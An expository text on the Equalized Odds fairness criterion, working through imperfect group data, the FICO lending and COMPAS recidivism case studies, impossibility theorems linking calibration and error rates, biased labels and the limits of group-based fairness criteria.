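Group records may be wrong. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied a lender that has unreliable records when it works out how to adjust a classifier, but knows the true group when it decides. They prove that the adjustment never widens the gap in either error rate under two conditions:

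- Among people with the same true group and label, errors in the records are unrelated to the classifier's answers.
- For each label, the shares of the two groups with wrong records add up to at most 1.

Suppose 20% of the group records in the opening example are wrong at random. The false-positive rates then appear to be 0.24 and 0.13 instead of 0.3 and 0.1, so the lender corrects too little. The true gap falls from 0.20 to about 0.08, and accuracy falls from 81.5% to 77.4%. A full correction would lower accuracy to 74.5%. Awasthi and colleagues also show that if either condition fails, the adjustment can leave the classifier less fair than before. This could happen if the records came from a program that guesses the group from the same features the classifier uses.

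A lender that does not know the true group when it decides might adjust its decisions by a predicted group instead. If the prediction comes from X, the result is still a rule based on X alone, so the existence condition still applies and the adjustment cannot help the lender that knows only income. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, found a similar failure for demographic parity with numerical targets. In their simulation, correcting by the predicted group left the true groups about as far apart as before, while a method that used the probability of each group brought them together. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) estimates hidden groups from patterns in the features and cautions that errors in these estimates may limit the protection of the true groups.

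The true gap may also be impossible to measure. Bharti and colleagues consider a developer with two separate datasets, one with features and labels and the other with features and groups. The developer can train a group predictor on the second dataset and apply it to the first, but no record contains both group and label, so the data do not determine each group's true error rates. Bharti and colleagues derive the largest gap consistent with the available data, provided the group predictor is accurate enough.

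This worst case can be large even with a good predictor. Suppose each combination of predicted group and label makes up a quarter of the population, and the predictor is wrong for 5% of people, equally often in each direction. Even if the error rates are equal across predicted groups, the true-positive rates of the true groups could differ by up to 20 percentage points. The gap is this large if all the predictor's errors concern people with positive labels, and the classifier approves everyone wrongly placed in one group and refuses everyone wrongly placed in the other.

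If errors in predicting group membership mostly run in one direction, equal rates across predicted groups may not be the safest choice. Suppose everyone misclassified belongs to group 0 but is predicted to be in group 1. With a true-positive rate of 0.8 in both predicted groups, the gap between the true groups could be as large as 33 percentage points. Lowering the rate in predicted group 1 to 0.7 reduces the largest possible gap to 21 points.

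## Credit scores and the COMPAS risk score

Most of the populations so far were invented. Two real scores, the FICO credit score and the COMPAS risk score for criminal defendants, show what Equalized Odds would require in practice. COMPAS also shows what happens when people ask for a second kind of fairness.

### Lending by credit score

Hardt and colleagues tested their criteria on FICO scores, which run from 300 to 850 and which US lenders widely use to predict default. People counted as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. The groups were Asian, white, Hispanic and Black. The test required only the size of each group, its distribution of scores and the share of people at each score who did not default, not individual records.

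Hardt and colleagues assumed that lending to a defaulter costs about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as refusing someone who would repay. A loan then breaks even when the chance of repayment is 82%. They calculated the most profitable lending rule under each of five policies.

| Policy | How the lender sets cutoffs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | One per group, where 82% of that group repay | 100% |
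| Same cutoff for everyone | Where 82% of all people repay | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per group, so that equal shares of repayers qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalized Odds | One or two per group, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One per group, so that equal shares of each group qualify | 69.8% |

Equalized Odds costs the lender much more than equal opportunity because the score predicts default better for white people than for the other groups. Under equal opportunity, the lender can make full use of the score in every group. Under Equalized Odds, all groups must have the same pair of error rates, so the lender is limited to pairs that every group can reach. Using a single cutoff for each group did not achieve the best of these pairs. In groups where the score could give better error rates than the shared ones, the lender approves everyone above an upper cutoff,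 refuses everyone below a lower one, and decides at random for the people in between. Several pairs of cutoffs can give the same error rates, so Hardt and colleagues chose the pair with the fewest people between the cutoffs.

Using the same cutoff for everyone is the only one of these policies that ignores race, as Regulation B generally requires US lenders to do. It also keeps nearly all the profit, so a lender has little financial reason to look for another policy.

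### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats scores of 5 or more as "higher risk" and gives these counts:

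| | Reoffended, higher risk | Reoffended, low risk | Did not reoffend, higher risk | Did not reoffend, low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1,369 | 532 | 805 | 990 |
| White defendants | 505 | 461 | 349 | 1,139 |

The positive label here is reoffending, so a positive prediction is bad for the defendant. The false-positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The true-positive rate was 72% for Black defendants and 52% for white defendants, so COMPAS missed a much larger share of white reoffenders. Chance cannot explain these gaps, since the 21-point difference in false-positive rates is about 13 times its standard error.

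Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that its score was fair by another standard. Matsui Smola and Smola describe this standard as calibration, which means that people with the same score reoffend equally often in both groups. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) attributes the calibration argument to other critics of ProPublica and says that Northpointe relied on predictive parity, which requires only that people labelled higher risk reoffend equally often in both groups.

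ProPublica's counts mostly support the company on predictive parity. Of the defendants labelled higher risk, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants reoffended, a difference of about two standard errors. The gap was larger among defendants labelled low risk, with 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants reoffending, a difference of almost four standard errors. ProPublica answered that the company was looking at the test from the point of view of its customers, mainly judges, and that things look very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal.

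ProPublica's data also contain an error. ProPublica removed people it could not follow for two years, but kept those among them who had already reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this, which lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false-positive and false-negative rates hardly change, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, but the predictive values do. If the correction removes the same share of reoffenders from both groups and leaves the error rates as they were, about 54% of Black and 50% of white defendants labelled higher risk reoffended. The main finding about error rates therefore still holds, but the higher-risk label was less reliable for both groups than it appeared in the original data.

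### Why equal predictive values led to unequal error rates

Chouldechova showed that the base rate ties these quantities together. Let v be the positive predictive value, which is the share of people labelled positive who really are positive. In a group with base rate π, true positives make up a share πt of the group and false positives a share (1 − π)f, so

v = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Solving for f gives

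f = π/(1 − π) × (1 − v)/v × t.

For Black defendants in ProPublica's data, the three factors are 1.06, 0.59 and 0.72, which multiply to 0.45. For white defendants they are 0.65, 0.69 and 0.52, which multiply to 0.23.

Suppose a new version of COMPAS had a predictive value of 61% and a true-positive rate of 62% in both groups. The base rates in these data are 51% and 39%, so the false-positive rates would have to be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. No change to the algorithm could remove this gap while keeping the other two quantities equal between the groups.

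There is one exception for informative but imperfect classifiers. If the false positive rate f is 0, the positive predictive value v is 1 whatever the base rate. Suppose half the repayers in each group have a guarantor and no defaulter does. A lender that approves exactly the people with a guarantor has equal error rates and positive predictive values across the groups, even if their base rates differ. But repayers will make up a larger share of the people it refuses in the group with the higher base rate.

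### Two ways to repair COMPAS

A court that had only the two risk categories could still randomize its decisions. The next table compares the original labels with the most accurate rule that meets Equalized Odds and the most accurate rule under which each label means the same in both groups. The figures come from ProPublica's original counts.

| | Original labels | Equalized Odds | Equal predictive values |
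|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, Black | 45% | 38% | 57% |
| False-positive rate, white | 23% | 38% | 12% |
| True-positive rate, Black | 72% | 62% | 78% |
| True-positive rate, white | 52% | 62% | 27% |
| Higher-risk people who reoffended, Black | 63% | 63% | 59% |
| Higher-risk people who reoffended, white | 59% | 51% | 59% |
| Low-risk people who reoffended, Black | 35% | 40% | 35% |
| Low-risk people who reoffended, white | 29% | 29% | 35% |
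| Overall accuracy | 65.1% | 61.6% | 62.2% |

To meet Equalized Odds, the court relabels a random 15% of the higher-risk Black defendants as low risk and a random 19% of the low-risk white defendants as higher risk. To equalise predictive values, it instead relabels 23% of low-risk Black defendants as higher risk and 48% of higher-risk white defendants as low risk. Correcting either inequality this way makes the other worse.

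Using all ten scores would make decisions less random. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) uses them to find the most accurate rule with equal predictive values. The rule keeps the cutoff of 5 for Black defendants but needs randomisation for white defendants, for whom the nearest simple equivalent is a cutoff of 6. This is a much milder change than the one in the table, partly because the paper gives each score the reoffending rate of both groups combined, which removes the differences between the groups' rates at the same score.

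A court that wants to jail few people who would not reoffend needs false-positive rates that are low as well as equal. According to Pinzón and colleagues, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) found that requiring this of COMPAS would make decisions about Black defendants almost random. By ProPublica's counts, a court using only the two risk categories would have to choose 11% of higher-risk Black defendants by lot, and treat all other Black defendants as low risk, to reach a false-positive rate of 5%. It would then catch only 8% of Black reoffenders. A higher cutoff on the ten-point score would catch more of them, so the result depends on how much detail the court can use as well as on how low the rate must be.

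A fixed score forces such trade-offs, but a better one might not. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that reducing false positives need not increase false negatives, and reports that its own results agree. This is possible when the current rule uses the available information poorly, or when new information becomes available. A better score must still satisfy Chouldechova's equation, which holds for any classifier.

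### Only a perfect score can be calibrated and compliant

The conflict is sharper for a score that is meant to be a probability. It is calibrated within each group if a fraction s of the group's members with score s are positive. It meets Equalized Odds if positives have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and negatives do too. When base rates differ, a score can meet both conditions only if it predicts every outcome perfectly.

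The proof needs only averages. Let m₁ be the average score of positives and m₀ that of negatives, which Equalized Odds makes the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so in each group

πₐ = πₐm₁ + (1 − πₐ)m₀.

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

π₀ − π₁ = (π₀ − π₁)(m₁ − m₀).

Since the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every positive must score 1 and every negative 0. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published this result in 2016. It requires only that the groups have equal average scores within each label, which is a weaker condition than Equalized Odds.

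Matsui Smola and Smola prove that the conflict remains when a score is not a probability but still has the same meaning in both groups. In that case, the score must determine the label exactly. They also show that a score can have both the same meaning and the same overall distribution in the two groups only if their base rates are equal.

Allowing a small difference helps only a little if prediction is poor. Suppose that a calibrated score's average among positives differs between the groups by at most γ, and likewise among negatives. Let d be the difference between the average scores of positives and negatives in either group. The same subtraction then gives

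γ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| × (1 − d).

We can turn the two COMPAS categories into a calibrated score by giving each defendant the reoffending rate for their own category and group. The average score is then 0.55 for Black reoffenders and 0.45 for white reoffenders, and 0.48 for Black non-reoffenders and 0.36 for white non-reoffenders. Within each group, d is less than 0.09, so γ must be at least 0.11. Even if d were 0.5, which would require far better prediction, γ would have to be at least 0.06.

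### Keeping calibration and equalising one kind of error

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) studies a way to relax Equalized Odds while keeping calibration. It equalises one measure of error, such as the average score of negatives, and lets the others differ. To do this, one can choose people at random from the group with the lower error and replace their scores with the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated because a random selection has the same share of positives as the group, but it contains less information about the people chosen.

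This relaxation cannot help with the COMPAS categories. White non-reoffenders have an average score of 0.36, while Black non-reoffenders average 0.48. Replacing every white defendant's score with the base rate would raise the white average only to 0.39. Before the two averages could be equal, the average scores of Black reoffenders and Black non-reoffenders would first have to differ by about 0.23, compared with 0.08 now.

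For yes-or-no decisions, *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* requires exactly equal predictive values across groups for both answers, then looks for the rule that comes closest to Equalized Odds. Calibrated scores alone do not guarantee equal predictive values, because a cutoff treats everyone above it the same. If one group has more people far above the cutoff, its approved members will repay more often. The method finds the pairs of predictive values each group can reach, using randomised decisions where necessary, and searches the pairs that both can reach. The rule closest to Equalized Odds was often about as accurate as the most accurate rule with equal predictive values.

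The paper applied the method to FICO scores for white and Black people. With no fairness requirement, the most accurate rule was right for 88.2% of people. Of those it approved, 91% of white people and 79% of Black people repaid. The best rule with equal predictive values was right for 86.8%, and 91% of approved people repaid in both groups. However, the share of repayers among refused Black people rose from 13% to 23%. For any base rate that fits these figures, this rule approves a smaller share of the Black people who would repay than the most accurate rule did. The 1.4-point loss in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to who is harmed. It also can't be compared with the 80.2% of profit that Hardt and colleagues found, because their study had four groups and counted defaults more heavily.

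### Equal error rates and equal selection rates

Earlier sections showed that, when base rates differ between groups, a classifier with equal error rates and equal selection rates contains no information about the label. The same holds for a score, because the argument applies at every cutoff.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* illustrates the choice with a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applications. One third of 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, but a tenth of 2,000 young workers would.

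| | Experienced: true-positive, false-positive, selected | Young: true-positive, false-positive, selected |
|---|---|---|
| Both criteria | 30%, 30%, 30% | 30%, 30%, 30% |
| Equalized Odds only | 70%, 30%, 43% | 70%, 30%, 34% |
| Equal selection only | 70%, 10%, 30% | 70%, 26%, 30% |

A bank that wants to meet both criteria can do no better than selecting 30% of applications at random. If it instead requires equal selection rates and equal true-positive rates, young workers who would not repay are more than twice as likely to be selected as experienced workers who would not repay.

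Equal selection rates are popular because an auditor can check them without knowing the true labels. The paper gives examples from the Netherlands, including an investigation of fraud checks on student grants. The investigation compared each group's share of the people selected with its share of the population, which is the same test in another form. The paper recommends finding out whether base rates differ before relying on this test. Base rates depend on the true labels, so this is hard to do when those labels are missing, which is when the test is most convenient.

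### How samples distort the trade-off

The FICO and COMPAS calculations use a few large categories, so their rates are fairly precise. When a lender has many features, it must estimate the chance of repayment for many small categories, so the apparent trade-off between accuracy and fairness can be badly wrong.

Pinzón and colleagues built an artificial population of 1,000 cases spread over 200 combinations of feature and group, or about five cases per combination. Suppose that cases in one combination have a 60% chance of a positive label. In a sample of five, negatives will outnumber positives 32% of the time, and a classifier fitted to that sample will then predict a negative label, even though a positive one is more likely. On average, the classifier's prediction will be correct for 70% of the cases in the sample but only 54% of new ones. Always predicting a positive label would be correct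 for 60% of new cases.

These errors distort the trade-off between accuracy and equal opportunity. Pinzón and colleagues found that the classifiers with the best combinations of the two in the sample fell well short of the best possible combinations in the population, while the classifiers that were best in the population looked inferior in the sample. Of the classifiers trained on one sample, the one optimized only for accuracy even had a smaller gap in true-positive rates in the population than the one optimized for equal opportunity.

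The distortion shrinks as samples grow. With 2,500 cases, each combination has about 12 or 13, and the chance of picking the wrong answer in the example falls to about 23%. Across 100 samples of this size, the classifiers trained for equal opportunity had an average gap close to zero in the population. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in that average, so a classifier trained on a single sample could still have a gap. A lender can evaluate its classifier more reliably by measuring both accuracy and error rates on people whose records it did not use to choose the classifier.

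### Estimating the limit from soft labels

Sharma and colleagues' soft-label method estimates the best possible trade-off without training a fair classifier. A soft label is a person's probability, η, of having a positive label. Without a fairness requirement, the lowest possible error is the smaller of η and 1 − η for each person, averaged over everyone.

Equal opportunity changes the cutoffs. Approving someone changes expected accuracy in proportion to 2η − 1. It also raises their group's true-positive rate in proportion to η/w, where w is the share of the whole population that is in the group and positive. If the lender puts a price λ on the gap in true-positive rates, it should approve people in the group with the higher rate when 2η − 1 is at least λη/w, and people in the other group when 2η − 1 is at least −λη/w. The cutoffs are therefore

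1/(2 − λ/w) and 1/(2 + λ/w),

each with its own group's w. For example, if w is 0.25 in both groups and λ is 0.1, the cutoffs are 0.63 and 0.42. The method estimates w and the cutoffs from one part of the data, then measures error and unfairness on the rest. By repeating this for different prices, it traces the trade-off.

Sharma and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of soft label: exact probabilities from an artificial population, the shares of human labellers who gave each answer for a set of images, and predictions of a logistic regression on the Adult census data. They compared it with four existing methods over five runs. For equal opportunity, its estimated error was lower than that of every other method that covered the criterion, and varied least between runs. For demographic parity, one of the other methods usually gave a lower estimate. They attribute this to that method's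 different bound, which does not necessarily match what any classifier can achieve.

The mathematical guarantees are conservative. For a 95% probability that the estimated error is within one percentage point of the truth, the formula requires about 860,000 people in the part of the data used to measure it, or about 34,000 for five points. The guarantees also assume that the soft labels are correct and that η varies continuously, which rules out a score with only ten values, such as COMPAS. They apply to one price chosen in advance, but the prices used to trace the curve are chosen from the data.

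The choice of soft labels may matter more than the number of people. If the logistic regression misses useful information in the census records, the estimated limit on error will be too high. If its probabilities are too close to 0 and 1, the estimate will be too low. Comparing the estimate with the errors of other methods cannot reveal that it is too low, because it would still fall below those errors.

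Adding a second penalty, for the gap in false-positive rates, would not be enough to extend the method to Equalized Odds. Equalized Odds often requires randomizing decisions in the group that is easier to predict, as it does with FICO scores. At the penalties that produce the best compliant rule, approving and refusing are equally good for everyone in that group, whatever their η, so the penalties no longer determine a cutoff. An estimate for Equalized Odds would require computing each group's attainable region and then finding the best point in the overlap.

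## What equal error rates leave open about fair treatment

A lender that uses an informative classifier meeting Equalized Odds can still make decisions that many would call unfair, because the error rates being equalised are averages over many people and are calculated from recorded outcomes.

### Making decisions worse for one group

To meet Equalized Odds, the lender in the opening example lends to 14 more people in group 1 who will default and, on average, to no more who will repay. Its decisions about group 0 stay the same. Critics call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. The equal opportunity criterion would have required no change.

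Meeting Equalized Odds can also help some people while lowering accuracy for every group. When the court in the COMPAS example adjusts its two risk categories to meet Equalized Odds, accuracy falls from 63.8% to 61.6% for Black defendants and from 67.0% to 61.6% for white defendants. But Black defendants who would not reoffend benefit, because the court labels fewer of them higher risk. With FICO scores, Hardt and colleagues found that Equalized Odds made it slightly harder for non-defaulters in every group to get loans. Other criteria can have similar effects. In one simulation in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019), a constraint on the false discovery rate (the share of positive predictions that are wrong) raised that rate in both groups.

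Hardt and colleagues defend Equalized Odds by the incentives it creates. Without it, the burden of a lender's poor predictions falls on the people it predicts badly. Equalized Odds shifts this burden to the lender, which can respond by collecting better data. Suppose the lender finds a feature that lowers group 0's false-positive rate from 0.3 to 0.1 with the same true-positive rate. With no fairness requirement, the lender's accuracy rises from 81.5% to 85.5%. Under Equalized Odds, it rises from 74.5% to 85.5%, because the lender also no longer has to make worse decisions about group 1 to equalize the error rates.

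The incentive is especially strong when the badly predicted group is small. If group 0 made up only 200 of 10,000 applicants, an unconstrained lender would make 16 more correct decisions with the new feature. A lender under Equalized Odds would make 1,388 more, nearly all of them about group 1.

This is a good reply when better features exist and the lender can afford them. But the lender could get almost the same gain if it stopped serving group 0, for example by closing branches where its members live. The lender also has no reason to keep predicting group 1 well, because its best compliant accuracy would stay at 74.5% even if steady income became as poor a guide to repayment in group 1 as it is in group 0.

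### Lotteries between identical applicants

In the uncoupled population, the best compliant classifier approves 68% of the people in group 1 who lack the feature. Two of them can submit identical applications and get different answers. Tang and Zhang see this as a weakness of any criterion that only compares groups and recommend finer-grained criteria when a decision matters greatly to the person concerned.

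One reply is that a lottery can be fair when people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided. If two children have equal claims to the last place at a school, drawing lots gives each the same chance, while any other method would need a reason to prefer one of them. A fixed cutoff also treats people who are almost alike differently, and it disadvantages the same people every time.

The reply works best when a lottery breaks ties among people the lender cannot tell apart. The lottery in the uncoupled population does more than break ties, because the lender ignores a feature it knows is informative in most of its decisions about group 1. Loans are also less scarce than school places, since a lender can usually approve everyone it expects to repay. A refused applicant can therefore object that the lender had no shortage of loans and could have used the informative feature.

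### Repeating the draw until the answer is yes

Tang and Zhang warn that people may use a randomised system in a way that removes its randomness. Their example is the credit-score policy with two cutoffs and a lottery for applicants between them. One of these applicants asks the bank to run the model again until it approves the loan. If the bank agrees, everyone above the lower cutoff eventually gets a loan. The policy then has a single cutoff for each group and in general no longer meets Equalized Odds.

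If the chance of approval is p in each run, the chance of at least one approval in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In group 1 of the uncoupled population, running the lottery three times raises the chance of approval from 0.28 to 0.63 for people with the feature and from 0.68 to 0.97 for people without it. The group's false-positive rate rises from 0.4 to 0.73 and its true-positive rate from 0.6 to 0.90. Group 0's rates stay at 0.4 and 0.6 because the lender uses no lottery there. With unlimited runs, the lender approves everyone in group 1 and overall accuracy falls to 46%. A loan officer who wanted to refuse people could instead repeat the lottery until it produced a refusal.

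The bank can prevent this by drawing once per applicant and keeping the result, or by replacing the draw with a hash function. Neither measure stops people from applying to several banks that draw independently.

### Subgroups

Two groups can have equal error rates even when the rates differ widely within each group. Suppose each of the four combinations of group and sex has the same number of repayers and a false-positive rate of 20%.

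| True-positive rate | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Group 1 | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Both groups | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The lender meets Equalized Odds for group and for sex separately. But in group 0, it approves 90% of the men who would repay and only 50% of the women who would. Matsui Smola and Smola cite a 2018 paper by Kearns and colleagues showing that an audit of a few subgroups can miss unfairness in others.

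One remedy is to let A stand for the combination of group and sex, and require equal error rates in all four subgroups. This works when there are few attributes. But ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 10,000 repayers would contain about ten from each. If the true-positive rate were 80% in every subgroup, the measured rates would typically differ from it by 13 percentage points. Adding a subgroup can also shrink the overlap of the attainable regions, but can never enlarge it.

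Equalized Odds cannot usefully be required for every possible subgroup. If each combination of features were its own subgroup, and each subgroup contained both positives and negatives, the lender would have no information to tell them apart within a subgroup. Only uninformative classifiers would then satisfy Equalized Odds. Someone must therefore decide which subgroups matter, and the criterion does not specify which.

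### Biased labels

Equalized Odds compares people with the same recorded outcome. Tang and Zhang assume that these records are unbiased and say that only this assumption justifies conditioning on them. This assumption often fails in criminal justice. As Corbett-Davies and Goel point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, US police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offences, particularly minor ones such as drug use. A model that predicts arrests can therefore overstate how often Black defendants offend. Practitioners often predict arrests for violent crime instead, because researchers believe those records are less biased.

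A fairness constraint can sometimes correct for biased records. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, studied training data in which some positives from a disadvantaged group, here group 0, may be missing or mislabeled. They asked when the most accurate classifier that looks fair on the biased data is also the most accurate on the true labels.

For example, an employer has records of 1,000 people in group 0 and 3,000 in group 1. Half of each group has a qualification. In both groups, 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people would do the job well. But the records wrongly list half of the good workers in group 0 as bad. Only 40% of qualified people in group 0 then appear to be good workers, so if the employer trusts the records, it hires nobody from that group.

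| Rule the employer chooses from the records | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels | True false-positive rate, group 0 | True false-positive rate, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 78.75% | 72.5% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Most accurate with equal opportunity | 76.25% | 80% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Most accurate with Equalized Odds | 68.75% | 72.5% | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Equal opportunity leads the employer to hire exactly the qualified people in both groups, which is the best rule for the true labels. Because the mislabelling is random, 80% of the correctly labelled good workers in group 0 are qualified, just as in group 1. Hiring the qualified therefore satisfies equal opportunity in the biased data. Refusing everyone in group 0 would require refusing everyone in group 1 too, which would reduce accuracy far more.

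Equalized Odds fails here because the mislabelled good workers count as negatives. Hiring the qualified workers therefore appears to produce a false-positive rate of 0.4 in group 0 and 0.2 in group 1. To close this apparent gap, the employer makes worse decisions about group 1, which creates a real gap in the opposite direction. Blum and Stangl prove more generally that Equalized Odds cannot recover the best classifier when labels are biased in this way, even if that classifier makes no errors on the true labels.

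Equalized Odds works if good workers in group 0 are missing from the data at random rather than mislabeled. Removing 90% of them at random leaves both error rates of every rule unchanged, because each rate is calculated only among people with the same label. The employer then returns to the best rule under either criterion.

Blum and Stangl's theorem covers equal opportunity when both problems occur together. It relies on strong assumptions:

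- The best classifier approves the same share of each group.
- Its answer is wrong for each person with the same probability δ, below one half, in both groups. Together with equal approval shares, this gives the groups equal base rates.
- The bias affects only group 0, and whether it affects a person depends on that person's label but not on other features.
- The data are unlimited.

Let r be group 0's share of the population, ν the share of its positives that the records mislabel, and β₁ and β₀ the shares of its positives and negatives that remain in the data. Equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

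(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r((1 − δ)β₁(1 − 2ν) − δβ₀) > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r((1 − δ)β₀ − δβ₁(1 − 2ν)) > 0.

The upper inequality ensures that, on the biased data, the best classifier does better than refusing everyone, and the lower one ensures that it does better than approving everyone. If group 0 is at most a quarter of the population and δ is below one third, both inequalities hold however severe the bias is, as long as some correctly labelled positives remain.

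Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They also allow δ to vary from person to person, provided that it stays below a limit under one half and the groups' base rates remain equal. Their proof shows why recovery is possible. If η is someone's true chance of being positive, the biased data give the chance as

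(1 − ν)η / ((1 − c)η + c), where c = β₀/β₁.

This rises with η, so the bias changes the probabilities in group 0 but not the ranking of its members. The fairness constraint then only needs to restore the correct cutoff.

The hardest assumption to check is that base rates are equal. The employer's records show 25% good workers in group 0 and 50% in group 1. Equal opportunity raises true accuracy from 72.5% to 80% if the records are wrong in the way described, but lowers it from 78.75% to 76.25% if they are right. The employer cannot tell from the records which is the case. Blum and Stangl give the example of crimes that different groups commit about equally often but for which police arrest them at very different rates. Even there, the bias may depend on features. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily and the classifier uses addresses, recorded offenders are no longer a random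 sample of offenders.

### One cutoff, two distributions of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel raise another objection, which would apply even with perfect labels. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same cutoff to everyone. A court would then detain defendants whose chance of committing a crime exceeds the harm of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, the cutoff is 50%.

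The next example has two groups of 1,000 defendants and only two levels of risk.

| | People with a 20% risk | People with a 60% risk | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Group 1 | 800 | 200 | 0.43 | 0.11 |

The court detains everyone with a 60% risk and releases everyone else. It treats people with the same risk alike, but both error rates differ greatly between the groups. Each group's error rates depend on how many of its members have each level of risk, including members far from the cutoff. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality.

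To meet Equalized Odds as accurately as possible, the court would have to release a third of the high-risk people in group 0 and detain an eighth of the low-risk people in group 1. Both groups would then have a true-positive rate of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.22. Accuracy would fall from 73% to 68.3%. The court would detain 100 people in group 1 with a 20% risk while releasing about 167 people in group 0 with a 60% risk.

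Authorities can also lower a false-positive rate without treating any defendant better. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) notes that police could do this by arresting more innocent people, whom the algorithm would then classify as low risk. In group 0, the court detains 200 of the 600 people who would not offend. If police arrested another 1,200 innocent people from the group and the court released them all, the false-positive rate would fall to 0.11, the same as in group 1, but the court would still detain the same 200 people.

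Defenders of error rates can reply that a single cutoff is only as fair as the risk estimates behind it. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves describe how a bank could discriminate by judging applicants only by neighbourhood and ignoring their income and credit history. If people in each neighbourhood default at the same rate regardless of group, the estimates are calibrated and the bank applies one cutoff to everyone. But it still refuses creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-default areas. An auditor would notice the problem from the minority's low true-positive rate.

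Unequal error rates are a reason to investigate, but they can result from real differences in risk or from poor information about one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different cutoffs for different groups can sometimes be right, for example if detention does more social harm in one group than in another. In that case, they would weigh the harms directly instead of equalising error rates.

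### Different causes, identical data

Hardt and colleagues call a criterion oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of group, label and prediction or score. Equalized Odds, equal opportunity, demographic parity and calibration are all oblivious. Hardt and colleagues prove that no oblivious criterion can distinguish between certain populations in which the same score has very different meanings.

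They describe two populations, each with two equally large groups, A = 1 and A = −1.

The payment-record population has the same numbers as the earlier example with driving records. Each applicant has a score X₂ for past payments. Among applicants who would repay, X₂ has the same distribution in both groups, and the same is true among those who would not. However, a much larger share of group 1 would repay. The best predictor of repayment is therefore X₂ + A, which adds a bonus for membership of group 1, while the best score that meets Equalized Odds is X₂ alone.

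In the wealth population, only wealth X₃ affects repayment. Someone with wealth x repays with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ), whatever their group, but group 1 is richer on average. The best predictor is X₃, which ignores the group. The best score that meets Equalized Odds is X₃ − A, which penalizes members of group 1.

Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of wealth so that group, label, best predictor and best compliant score have the same joint distribution in both populations. Suppose the best predictor is 1 for two applicants, one from each group, so that both have an 88% chance of repaying. The best compliant score is 0 for the applicant from group 1 and 2 for the applicant from group −1. In the payment-record population, these scores are the applicants' payment records, and using them stops the lender from judging people by their group. But in the wealth population the two applicants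 are equally rich, so the correction treats them differently because of their group.

All three features can occur in one population, with X₃ equal to X₂ plus A, and data on all of them would still not show which affects repayment. An auditor would need outside knowledge of the causes, for example from an experiment that changed people's wealth. Hardt and colleagues conclude that meeting their criterion does not prove fairness and violating it does not prove unfairness. They see the criterion as a way to find and measure concerns that need closer study.

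### The Pokémon theorem

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, under a particular definition of fairness, no finite list of criteria, however long, is enough to ensure it. They named this result the Pokémon theorem, after the slogan "gotta catch 'em all", because any such list misses at least one criterion.

The idea is visible in a small case. Suppose defaulters have the same distribution of credit histories in both groups, but repayers do not.

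| Repayers' credit history | Excellent | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Group 1 | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |

A lender that approves people with excellent or good histories meets Equalized Odds, with a true-positive rate of 70% in both groups. If it approved only people with excellent histories, it would not meet Equalized Odds, because its true-positive rates would be 40% and 30%.

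We can write the difference between the groups as the list (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) and the approving rule as (1, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 0, so the two lists are perpendicular and the rule shows no difference between the groups. If we use the difference itself as a test, the same calculation gives 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and the result is positive whenever the groups differ at all. The difference is therefore a test that the groups fail, and it is perpendicular to every test that they pass.

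Matsui Smola and Smola extend this argument to features with infinitely many values. They use a kernel, a measure of similarity between people, to represent each group's distribution as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space, and they choose the kernel so that different distributions always have different vectors. Each criterion is a direction in this space, and two groups satisfy it when the difference between their vectors is perpendicular to that direction. If the groups' distributions differ, the direction of that difference is another criterion, and the groups violate it.

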